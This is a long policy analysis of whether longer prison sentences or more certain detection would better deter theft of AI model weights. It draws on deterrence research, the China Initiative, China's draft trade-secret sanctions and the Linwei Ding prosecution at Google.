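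Accomplices are an important exception, because a foreign service that needs an employee's help has to find someone willing to risk prison. Security makes that person easier to identify by limiting how many people have access and recording what they do. An employee who is one of 20 people with access to the weights has more reason to fear an investigation than one of 2,000. The law adds the threat of prison, which security cannot provide, although existing penalties may already be heavy enough.

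Other kinds of law could help more directly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, access to government information or new statutory powers to vet staff properly. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues call for public investment in protections that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Congress could support vetting and fund these protections without changing the penalties for theft. It would also have to ensure that stronger legal protection did not lead companies to spend less on their own security.

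The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted deterrence as well as security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority, ahead of better hardware for protecting weights. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could increase its business. That is a reason for caution about the paper's support for security audits, but it hardly explains why deterrence ranked first. The priority is for "clear government policies", which could mean diplomatic or intelligence responses as easily as criminal law, so the ranking gives little support to longer prison terms.

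### What would have to be true

The case for putting security first depends on the assumptions that foreign intelligence services are a serious threat to model weights and that punishment seldom affects their decisions. If the most likely thieves are employees acting for themselves, or companies that depend on American customers, the law can deter more theft than this argument implies.

Security also has to be ready in time. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, when level 5 security might only just be available. A year's delay could leave the most valuable models exposed when states want them most. Developers would also have to keep paying for security while rivals spend less, unless governments paid for it or required it.

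The defences must work against attackers whose best methods are unknown outside their own intelligence services. RAND's security levels give developers a reasonable target, but a developer could meet every requirement and still have its weights stolen without ever finding out.

Finally, one developer's security helps only if thieves cannot easily get something similar elsewhere. If several companies have similarly capable models, a foreign intelligence service can steal from the one with the weakest protection.

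## The case that harsher penalties would do harm

Some critics think harsher penalties would do harm as well as fail to stop the thieves. Foreign intelligence officers are hard to arrest, so prosecutors who want results may go after people who are easier to reach, including some who have stolen nothing. The critics' main example is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign that ran from 2018 to 2022.

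### The China Initiative

The department launched the Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage, but Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that it mostly targeted university scientists of Chinese origin, typically for failing to tell grant agencies about their links with Chinese institutions. By their count, the government openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted two dozen. Rowe examined the cases against professors for the *William & Mary Law Review* and found that none of the professors was charged with economic espionage.

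Some of the prosecutions failed. Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, lost his laboratory after his arrest in January 2021, and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) wrote that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing to China. This is a judgement from an editorial by the editor of the *Science* journals, not a count. The department announced the end of the programme the day before the editorial appeared.

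Supporters of harsher penalties could reasonably call the Initiative a bad comparison, because an offence of stealing weights would have nothing to do with grant forms. Studies of the Economic Espionage Act are harder to dismiss, because prosecutors would use that law against a weight thief. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* analysed a random sample of 136 cases under the Act from 1997 to 2015, with 187 individual defendants. It found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. The study inferred race from names and relied on court documents, which can show that a case failed but don't always show that the defendant did nothing wrong. It also acknowledges that some causes of the disparity may be benign.

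A later study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, covered 1996 to 2020. MIT Technology Review reported that the study found people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the Act and significantly less likely to be convicted. The two studies cover overlapping periods, so its results are only partly independent of the earlier study's. Longer sentences would also be imposed unevenly if past patterns continued. According to *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, convicted defendants with Chinese names tended to receive harsher sentences than those with Western names.

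### Scientists who were never charged

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to say this.

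These figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers could not draw a random sample, and they warn that both biases they identified would exaggerate the harm. The Initiative was also only one cause of fear. 67 per cent of respondents cited government investigations as a reason they felt unsafe, and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

Considering leaving is also much easier than leaving. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who returned to China. By 2018, the yearly number of junior scholars returning was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and the number of experienced scholars was three to four times. By 2021, both had reached five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. These broad ranges suggest that returns by experienced scholars sped up noticeably after 2018, while returns by junior scholars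 may only have continued their earlier rise. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures rose by 75 per cent after the Initiative began and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. Some of that increase would have happened without the Initiative.

The departures included people in AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and learning at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and he became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yet *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that about half had started after 2018. The study still reports damage among mid- and late-career professors. A list of current professors is a poor measure of how many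 have left, but it suggests that the Initiative did not stop universities from recruiting.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) has the strongest design. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which fund most federal medical research, began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign support. The researchers compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China, and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's publications fell by 2.1 per cent relative to the second's, and citations to its work fell by 10.1 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic.

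By July 2021 the disclosed investigations had involved 214 scientists, so the effect reached many more people than those under suspicion. In interviews, several scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China. However, the Justice Department launched its own campaign in the same year that the investigations began, so the comparison cannot separate the fear of losing a grant from the fear of prison. Also, most staff at AI companies don't depend on federal grants.

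The effect on students may matter more to those companies in the long run. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. They measured the effect of all the tensions between the United States and China, and prosecutions are a small part of those. Still, so many top AI researchers come from China that even a modest effect could harm American developers more than many thefts would.

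### Engineers who change jobs

Critics also worry about engineers who leave one American company for another. An engineer who has spent three years training frontier models remembers which methods worked, which failed and roughly how much each attempt cost. Some of this knowledge is ordinary professional skill, and some may be the employer's trade secret. Villasenor's distinction between general experience and a company's algorithms is clear enough in principle, but an engineer in a job interview may not be able to tell which is which.

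Longer possible sentences might discourage cautious engineers from changing jobs and cautious employers from hiring them. An employer could also threaten a criminal complaint to keep people from leaving. This would be a notable change in California, which generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

If fewer employees changed jobs, useful ideas would probably spread more slowly. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that wants a much firmer response to Chinese espionage, accepts in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) that the movement of talent is legitimate and even benefits innovation. The report also treats employees who look for new work with stolen information as part of an organised Chinese campaign. A company that expects departing staff to take its secrets may tell fewer employees about its research, which would also slow innovation.

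The evidence on moves between countries is better. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, counted patent citations to the work of scientists with American doctorates. When a scientist leaves, the American share of those citations falls from 70 to 50 per cent, while the destination country's share rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Location affects who uses a scientist's work, but the United States still benefits from those who leave. It would benefit less from an engineer who joined a secretive foreign AI company, because much of that engineer's later work would go unpublished.

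None of this shows how a longer sentence for trade-secret theft would affect moves between American laboratories. Critics who say that raising the maximum from 10 years to 20 would hardly affect a thief also need to explain why it would frighten an honest engineer. They can answer that honest people may be more cautious than thieves and know less about the law. But the evidence from universities suggests that people react to investigations and arrests they hear about, and Congress could lengthen sentences without causing more of either. More prosecutions would be more likely than longer sentences to discourage job changes, but also more likely to deter theft.

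### Objections to H.R. 8283

The Center for Data Innovation, another technology think tank, supports the bill against model extraction but wants Congress to amend it first. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies, change often and forbid many harmless activities. She would limit the definition to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities.

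Maldonado also worries about the public list of attackers, because officials would probably rely on AI companies' claims without checking them independently and could harm an organisation they had wrongly identified. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each entry, even where it has to protect its sources. She also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing, because political pressure can extend a law beyond its original targets.

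Her last objection concerns the government's own conduct. The Defense Department's AI strategy for 2026 calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work, but commercial models refuse many military questions, so the department has a reason to train around the refusals. Maldonado considers this different from fraudulent extraction because the government has bought or licensed the models, but she wants Congress to say so in the bill.

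Her argument is only about distillation. If Congress extended the bill to copied weights, her complaint about terms of service would hardly apply to the new part, since no ordinary customer downloads a closed model's weights by accident. Published evidence would be needed even more, because the case against a company accused of running stolen weights might rest on a secret source or on similarities between two models. A company that had trained its own model honestly would find such an accusation very hard to answer.

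### China's draft rules

Sanctions can also lead to retaliation against companies that had no part in the dispute. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets from Google. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" the next day, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 26 October the ministry published draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets.

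National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026) translates all ten articles. The ministry could act when an infringement endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or poses an "actual threat" to them. It could then:

- restrict or ban the foreign company's trade with China and its new investment there;
- refuse entry to its staff, or cancel their work and residence permits;
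- impose a fine, for which the draft gives no upper limit;
- take "other necessary measures".

The draft does not define a Chinese trade secret. The accused could make statements and present a defence, but Legal 500's *China’s Ministry Of Commerce Proposes Sanctions On Foreign Companies* (2026) points out that the draft provides for no hearing, advance notice, standard of proof or court review. The article advises any American company preparing a trade-secret claim against a Chinese partner to assume the partner may report the company to the ministry in response. The rules could therefore discourage American companies from using the civil remedies they already have.

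The ministry accepted comments until 24 November, and the rules would take effect as soon as it issued them. It does not appear to have published a final text by the start of December.

The timing suggests retaliation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the draft as one of a longer series of Chinese measures. In June, China extended trade-secret protection explicitly to data and algorithms, and since September it has been able to stop some people who break its technology export rules from leaving the country. Steptoe also notes that many of the proposed penalties resemble ones China can already impose under other laws. Officials may have been working on the draft well before the sanctions. On 1 December, the ministry called China's recent laws defensive and said they did not target any particular country, according to the state newspaper Global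 Times (*China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

The harm would vary greatly between developers. A developer that sells nothing in China has little trade to lose, though its Chinese-born staff might worry about visiting their families. A larger technology company with suppliers or customers there has much more to lose. The United States is in a weak position to complain that China's draft doesn't require a trial, because it designed its own sanctions to work without one.

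### Would a narrow offence avoid these costs?

Supporters of harsher penalties can reply that Congress could write an offence covering only people who copy weights in bulk without permission and intend to misuse them. This offence would not cover a professor who forgot to declare a Chinese grant. An engineer can't memorise a terabyte of weights, so he would know whether he had taken the file, and the company's logs might confirm it.

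This is a good answer to the worry about job changes if the new offence is separate. If Congress instead lengthened the sentences in the Economic Espionage Act, the increase would apply to every kind of trade secret, including the training methods that engineers remember when they change jobs. Congress might also broaden a separate offence later, since developers would have a reason to ask it to cover those methods too.

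Requiring proof of intent protects defendants less than it seems to. The Economic Espionage Act has always required it, and the disparities in prosecutions appeared anyway. The requirement helps a defendant only once a prosecutor or court looks closely at the evidence, and by then he may have lost his job and most of his savings. A judge dismissed the economic espionage charges against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer at the centre of the October sanctions, only after a jury had convicted him, about two years after prosecutors first brought a case. The Justice Department is appealing, and Ding received a 12-month sentence for his trade-secret theft convictions.

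Good access records would help innocent employees more than careful drafting would, because investigators could use them to find the account that copied the file rather than pursue colleagues who merely share the suspect's nationality. But an intruder may have used an innocent employee's account, so investigators would still need to establish who copied the file.

A narrow criminal offence would not reduce Chinese retaliation for sanctions, since Beijing objects to the penalties on its companies and denies the theft. Prosecuting an insider may provoke a weaker response than sanctioning a company, but it would leave the company free to keep using the weights.

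## Does a longer sentence deter, or a likelier one?

Congress can raise a maximum sentence by changing one number in a statute. Making punishment more likely is harder, because the government has to pay for investigators, gather evidence and sometimes persuade another country to arrest a suspect. If both deterred thieves equally, longer sentences would be the cheaper choice.

### Becker's model of crime

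The economist Gary Becker published the best-known model of this choice in 1968. In a later reprint, Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if he expects to end up better off than if he had spent his time and money on something else. His expected benefit is

*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Here *Y* is what he gains from the offence, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *p* is the chance of conviction and *U* is the satisfaction he gets from a given sum. If satisfaction rises in proportion to money, the formula reduces to *Y* − *p* × *f*. Doubling the chance of conviction then deters him exactly as much as doubling the punishment.

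When two punishments are equal on average, attitudes to risk can determine which deters more. A 50 per cent chance of one year in prison and a 5 per cent chance of ten years both average six months. Someone who dislikes gambling would fear the ten-year sentence more, and someone who enjoys it would fear the one-year sentence more. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment, and two early studies of seven felonies usually found the same. In his model, this means that criminals like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face.

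The model can also justify harsh penalties. Catching people is expensive, so if offenders care only about the average punishment, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. Becker thought this might explain the severe punishments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when criminals were unlikely to be caught. The same approach seems to suit weight theft, which may be hard to detect and harder to trace.

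### Why longer sentences deter less than the model implies

Becker discounted future years when he calculated how heavily a prison sentence penalises an offender, so lost earnings and freedom count for less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the second decade of a 20-year sentence counts for only 39 per cent as much as the first, and for even less if the offender is less patient. Doubling a sentence from 10 to 20 years therefore adds much less to the expected penalty than doubling the chance of conviction, which doubles it.

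People also have to know about a penalty before it can deter them. The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) cites research showing that offenders often don't know the penalties they face. Engineers at AI companies can look up the law, but probably few could say whether the maximum for copying weights is 10 years or 15. Many would never hear of an increase to 20 unless their employer told them.

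Offenders may also be confident that they will escape. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) describes the certainty of being caught as a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. According to another of the institute's summaries, even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals see only a slim chance of being caught.

In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the leading criminologist Nagin points out that an arrest can damage someone's social and economic standing and lose them the respect of friends and family, whatever sentence follows. These losses could be severe for an engineer, because few AI companies would give someone arrested for stealing a rival's weights access to their own.

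Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of economic research, notes that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Even a small chance of being caught can therefore influence them, and where the perceived chance is very low, a slight increase may have a large effect. One well-publicised arrest of a weight thief could deter more people than a calculation of average sentences would suggest.

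### Evidence from prisons and policing

These ideas are hard to test because crime affects punishment as well as the reverse. Nagin rejects the comparisons of American states from the 1960s and 1970s partly for this reason, and his criticism probably applies to the two early studies that Becker cited. He and the National Research Council rely more on a few studies with credible comparison groups.

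Of these, California's "three strikes" law is the clearest example of a longer sentence deterring crime. The law set a minimum of 25 years for a third serious offence. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second qualifying offence but convicted of a lesser one. The first group faced the 25-year minimum for its next serious offence, and its arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower. The effect is substantial, but it took an enormous increase in punishment to produce. These people had also been through the courts at least twice, so they probably knew the rule.

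Other increases in sentence length had less effect. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took on gun cases so that offenders faced much longer sentences, and Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect. Lee and McCrary found that offending in Florida fell only very slightly at age 18, when people move to the harsher adult courts, and the fall was not statistically significant.

Making jail more likely after an arrest may not deter crime. In a national survey Hjalmarsson studied, young men who reached the age of adult responsibility thought their chance of going to jail if arrested for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters, but that there is almost no evidence on whether more certain punishment after arrest does. The research therefore offers little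 support for a mandatory prison term for weight theft, which would change only what happens after conviction.

Short punishments can work if they are nearly certain. In a randomised trial, the immediate threat of a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. In Hawaii, probationers who faced a day or two of confinement for each violation failed far fewer drug tests and had fewer arrests. The National Research Council cautioned in 2014 that nobody had repeated the Hawaiian results elsewhere, and that the probationers might have been responding to an authority figure. It still concluded that short sentences can deter, and that the extra effect of lengthening already long ones is "modest at best".

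Most of the evidence that likelier punishment deters crime comes from policing. Washington, D.C. seems to have had about 50 per cent more police on duty during high terrorism alerts, and crime around the National Mall fell. In one experiment, roughly doubling police patrols at high-crime places reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose presence discourages people from starting a crime. He found only limited evidence that catching criminals afterwards deters others, and he doubts that better investigations do much to increase the risk of arrest.

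This makes the evidence harder to apply to weight theft, which does not happen in public. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. An engineer copying files is more like a fraudster than a robber. The closest equivalent to a police officer might be a colleague who has to approve each transfer, or an alarm that everyone in the company knows about. The policing studies therefore support visible controls inside a developer at least as well as they support a bigger budget for investigators.

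Other reviews mostly agree about severity, though not all are independent of Nagin. The National Research Council's chapter draws heavily on his work, and the National Institute of Justice took its five points from one of his essays. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last in a review of how people perceive the risk of punishment, but the National Research Council considers the evidence on speed ambiguous.

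Even so, Durlauf and Nagin see overwhelming evidence that punishment has substantial deterrent effects in a range of settings. Rupp, in *Meta Analysis of Crime and Deterrence*, likewise found more evidence for a deterrent effect than against one in a field with over 840 published studies. Dölling, Entorf and colleagues (2009) examined 700 studies in *Is Deterrence Effective?* and found the clearest effects for minor crimes and administrative offences. They found no indication that the death penalty deters homicide, and warned that a study's methods influence its result.

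Researchers also know considerably less about prison terms of 10 years or more, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (2024). The maximums for trade-secret theft are already that long, so any increase would fall in this less-understood range.

### Crimes committed for a company

Research on corporate crime is more relevant to a company that buys stolen weights. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of offences that people commit on behalf of a company. It left out crimes with mainly personal motives, so it offers little guidance on an engineer who sells the weights for his own profit.

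The table gives some of its average correlations between a legal measure and lower offending. Zero means no relationship, and a positive number is consistent with deterrence.

| Measure | Whose offending | Studies | Average correlation | 95 per cent confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
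| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions had no consistent effect. Combinations of measures did better, but even the largest correlation in the table would account for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in offending. The results for regulatory policy conflict, because eight other studies, which compared groups of companies, found a significant deterrent effect. All these figures come from studies that compared people or companies at one point in time, so they cannot show what caused the differences. Simpson and colleagues also found that the least rigorous designs tended to show stronger effects.

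Two years later, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect. They recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry. American officials could do this with a company in California, but they have no power to inspect a laboratory in Beijing.

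### How far this applies to professional thieves

Weight thieves differ from most of the offenders in these studies. In one survey that the National Research Council cites, 32 per cent of state prisoners said they had been high on drugs when they committed their crime. A person who steals weights may plan for months, understand the law and have a valuable career to lose. Such a person could respond more to a long sentence than a burglar would. Becker's model supports this, because people who could earn more outside prison lose more income while they are in it.

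But careful planners also try to avoid getting caught. A professional who goes ahead has probably convinced himself that the risk of being caught is small, in which case the length of the sentence matters little to him.

Burglars also take the same risk many times. Victims report only about half of all crimes in the United States, and there are about five reported burglaries for every arrest. If half of burglaries go unreported too, roughly one in ten leads to an arrest. In a survey from the 1970s, the median burglar in California's prisons had committed about six a year. At those odds, a burglar who committed six would have a 47 per cent chance of being arrested at least once. A weight thief may need to steal only once, so even at the same odds per theft, he could be much less likely to be arrested than the burglar.

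### From theft to punishment

Nagin describes certainty as the product of several probabilities, each of which depends on the step before. For weight theft, four links matter:

- **Detection:** someone discovers that a thief has copied the weights.
- **Attribution:** investigators identify the thief.
- **Custody:** police in a country willing to prosecute or extradite the thief make an arrest.
- **Conviction:** a court finds the thief guilty.

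The example below compares an insider in the United States with a state hacker who stays abroad. Its probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has enough cases to estimate the real ones.

| | Insider in the US | State hacker abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Custody | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Conviction | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance of all four | 0.252 | 0.00225 |
| Expected time in prison from a 10-year sentence | 2.5 years | 8 days |
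| Expected time from a 20-year sentence | 5 years | 16 days |

Doubling a 10-year sentence adds two and a half years to the insider's expected term and 8 days to the hacker's. Even a 50-year sentence would give the hacker an expected term of only about six weeks. Custody is by far the least likely step in punishing him, and an indictment does not make it more likely unless he travels somewhere that will arrest him. Better detection would help little, because even if the developer noticed every theft, the hacker's expected term from a 10-year sentence would rise only from 8 days to 16.

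The longer sentence adds two and a half years to the insider's expected prison time, which is a serious increase. In this simple calculation, certain detection would add just as much without any change in the law. But if the insider discounts future prison time at 10 per cent a year, the longer sentence adds the equivalent of about 8 months served now, while certain detection adds about 20.

The example also assumes that judges would impose the longer sentence. Several older studies of laws meant to add prison time for gun crimes found no clear evidence of deterrence, but the National Research Council notes that sentences in those cases had not increased. Sentences for weight theft might not increase either if Congress raised only the maximum. Linwei Ding's 12-month sentence was far below the current maximum.

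### When the stakes are very large

Supporters of longer sentences can object that evidence from probationers and burglars is a poor guide to how someone who has been offered a fortune will behave. They might argue that a much bigger reward requires a bigger penalty.

Becker's formula supports them up to a point. For someone indifferent to risk, an offence is worth committing whenever *Y* is larger than *p* × *f*. Suppose a foreign company offers an insider $20 million, and he faces the 25.2 per cent chance of conviction from the table. To deter him, the punishment must be at least as bad for him as losing $79 million. The current maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft is ten years in prison, which will not deter him if he would pay $50 million to avoid it.

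If he cared equally about every year, doubling his sentence would raise its cost to him to $100 million and deter him. If he discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, the cost would rise to only about $69 million, and he would still take the offer. Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 80 per cent would be just enough to deter him without a longer sentence. At the hacker's odds, deterring a theft for the same reward would take a punishment that cost the hacker $8.9 billion, more than any court could impose on an individual.

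A harsher penalty can therefore matter to an insider who is close to changing his mind and has a real chance of being caught. It could also matter to companies from which a court can collect a fine. The research does not refute the objection, since none of the main prison studies looked at people deciding whether to commit a crime for tens of millions of dollars.

Researchers could learn more from a confidential record of attempted thefts of valuable trade secrets, including failed ones. A fall in completed thefts might only mean that security had improved, whereas a fall in attempts after a well-publicised increase in sentences would be better evidence of deterrence. Researchers would also need to compare the change with trends in similar crimes whose penalties had not changed, and with only a few known cases a year, they might wait a long time for a clear answer.

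An experiment with AI company staff would be quicker. Researchers could describe an offer for the weights, randomly vary the payment, the chance of being caught and the prison sentence, and ask staff anonymously whether a colleague would accept. Answers about an imaginary theft might not match what people would do, but the experiment could show whether a longer sentence matters more as the payment grows. Undercover agents who pose as buyers might have better evidence. If insiders demanded more money after Congress increased the penalty, at least some of them would have considered the longer sentence.

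## Are insiders deterred?

Insiders usually live where the police can arrest them, and they have careers to lose, so longer sentences should deter them more than other thieves. The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whose prosecution concerned the hardware and software used to train large models, not the weights. But he was well paid, trusted and living in California, much like an engineer who could copy weights.

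### How Ding took the files, and how Google found out

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. He began uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's summary of the original indictment. He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Hacker News reports that they covered Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a specialised network card.

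Around June 2022, while he was copying files, Ding was discussing the post of chief technology officer at Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded a company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that it only needed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform.

Google had a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, but it does not seem to have raised an alarm during the first year of the employee's uploads. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Google noticed him uploading more files in December 2023, and that he told a company investigator he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his own company at an investor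 conference in China, and passed the information to the FBI within days, according to The Wire China. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024 and confiscated his passport, and prosecutors charged him two months later.

About 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and Google's questions. Prosecutors also alleged that he had someone else scan his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. If so, he had thought about getting caught and believed he could avoid it. A longer prison sentence has little effect on someone who expects to avoid getting caught.

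### The espionage convictions and why they fell

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on 14 counts. Prosecutors had sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged him with one count of trade-secret theft and one count of economic espionage for each. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China*.

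Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and upheld the other seven. He ruled that the evidence did not prove that Ding intended or knew, at the time of the thefts, that they would benefit the Chinese government. The thefts that prosecutors put to the jury ended in April 2023, but their best evidence that Ding planned to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 or later. At a hearing before the ruling, prosecutors argued that he had had the plan since May 2022. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking government support. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

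The judge also found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

The Justice Department is appealing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding, but an appeal court must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, which should help the government. If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

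The ruling matters for weight theft because an insider may copy the weights first and look for a buyer later. Prosecutors would then struggle to prove that the copying was espionage, and a maximum of 20 or 25 years for espionage would not help them. They could still charge a later sale to a foreign government as a separate act of espionage if they could prove the sale and present it clearly to the jury.

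### A sentence of 12 months less a day

Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay just over $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

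The theft convictions alone carried up to ten years each, but federal guidelines recommended a sentence of zero to six months. The actual sentence was about twice the top of that range.

Federal judges must consider the guidelines but need not follow them. For trade-secret theft, the calculation starts at offence level 6 and adds levels according to the financial loss. The court uses the greater of the loss the theft caused and the loss the thief intended. The table shows how the sentencing range for a first offender rises with the loss, under the rules in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding and before any other adjustments.

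| Loss the court finds | Offence level | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 to 6 months |
| $1 million | 20 | 33 to 41 months |
| $30 million | 28 | 78 to 97 months |
| $300 million | 34 | 151 to 188 months |

Ding's lawyers argued that his range should be at the bottom because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that he intended one. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that they cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling. Restitution can include expenses that the guideline calculation leaves out, such as the cost of helping investigators,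 so the restitution order is consistent with a finding of no loss.

The loss of the espionage counts also helped Ding, because the sentencing guidelines add four offence levels when a thief knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government. They also set a minimum total of level 14 in such cases, where the usual range is 15 to 21 months in prison.

Chhabria decided that zero to six months was too little. He said a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow", given either the seriousness of the crime or the need to deter Ding and others. The defence had argued that Ding would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, faced possible removal from the United States, and had already suffered enough publicity to deter other people. Nagin's point that an arrest can be damaging whatever sentence follows gives that argument some support. But the argument applies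 to almost every professional who steals, so a court that accepted it would seldom send one to prison.

### What a higher maximum would change

Peter Williams was convicted under the same statute as Ding, which has a ten-year maximum, but received a much longer sentence. Williams, an Australian, ran a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that developed hacking tools for Western governments. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker, which the United States later sanctioned. He pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months.

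<br>

Williams sold what he took and Ding apparently sold nothing, but much of the gap comes from the size of the loss. The statutory maximum explains none of it. If Congress had doubled the maximum to 20 years before the thefts, the guideline calculation would have started one level higher, which would have left Ding's range at zero to six months and raised Williams's by only about a tenth.

A thief who copied weights could face a much higher sentencing range than Ding, because the guidelines let a judge count the cost of developing a trade secret when estimating the loss from its theft. Stealing a model that cost $300 million to develop could therefore produce a range of 151 to 188 months, which is above the ten-year maximum for a single count. A judge can impose sentences on several counts one after another, and prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts because he took seven kinds of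 secret. An engineer who copied one weights file might face only one count, and this is the clearest case in which a higher maximum would matter.

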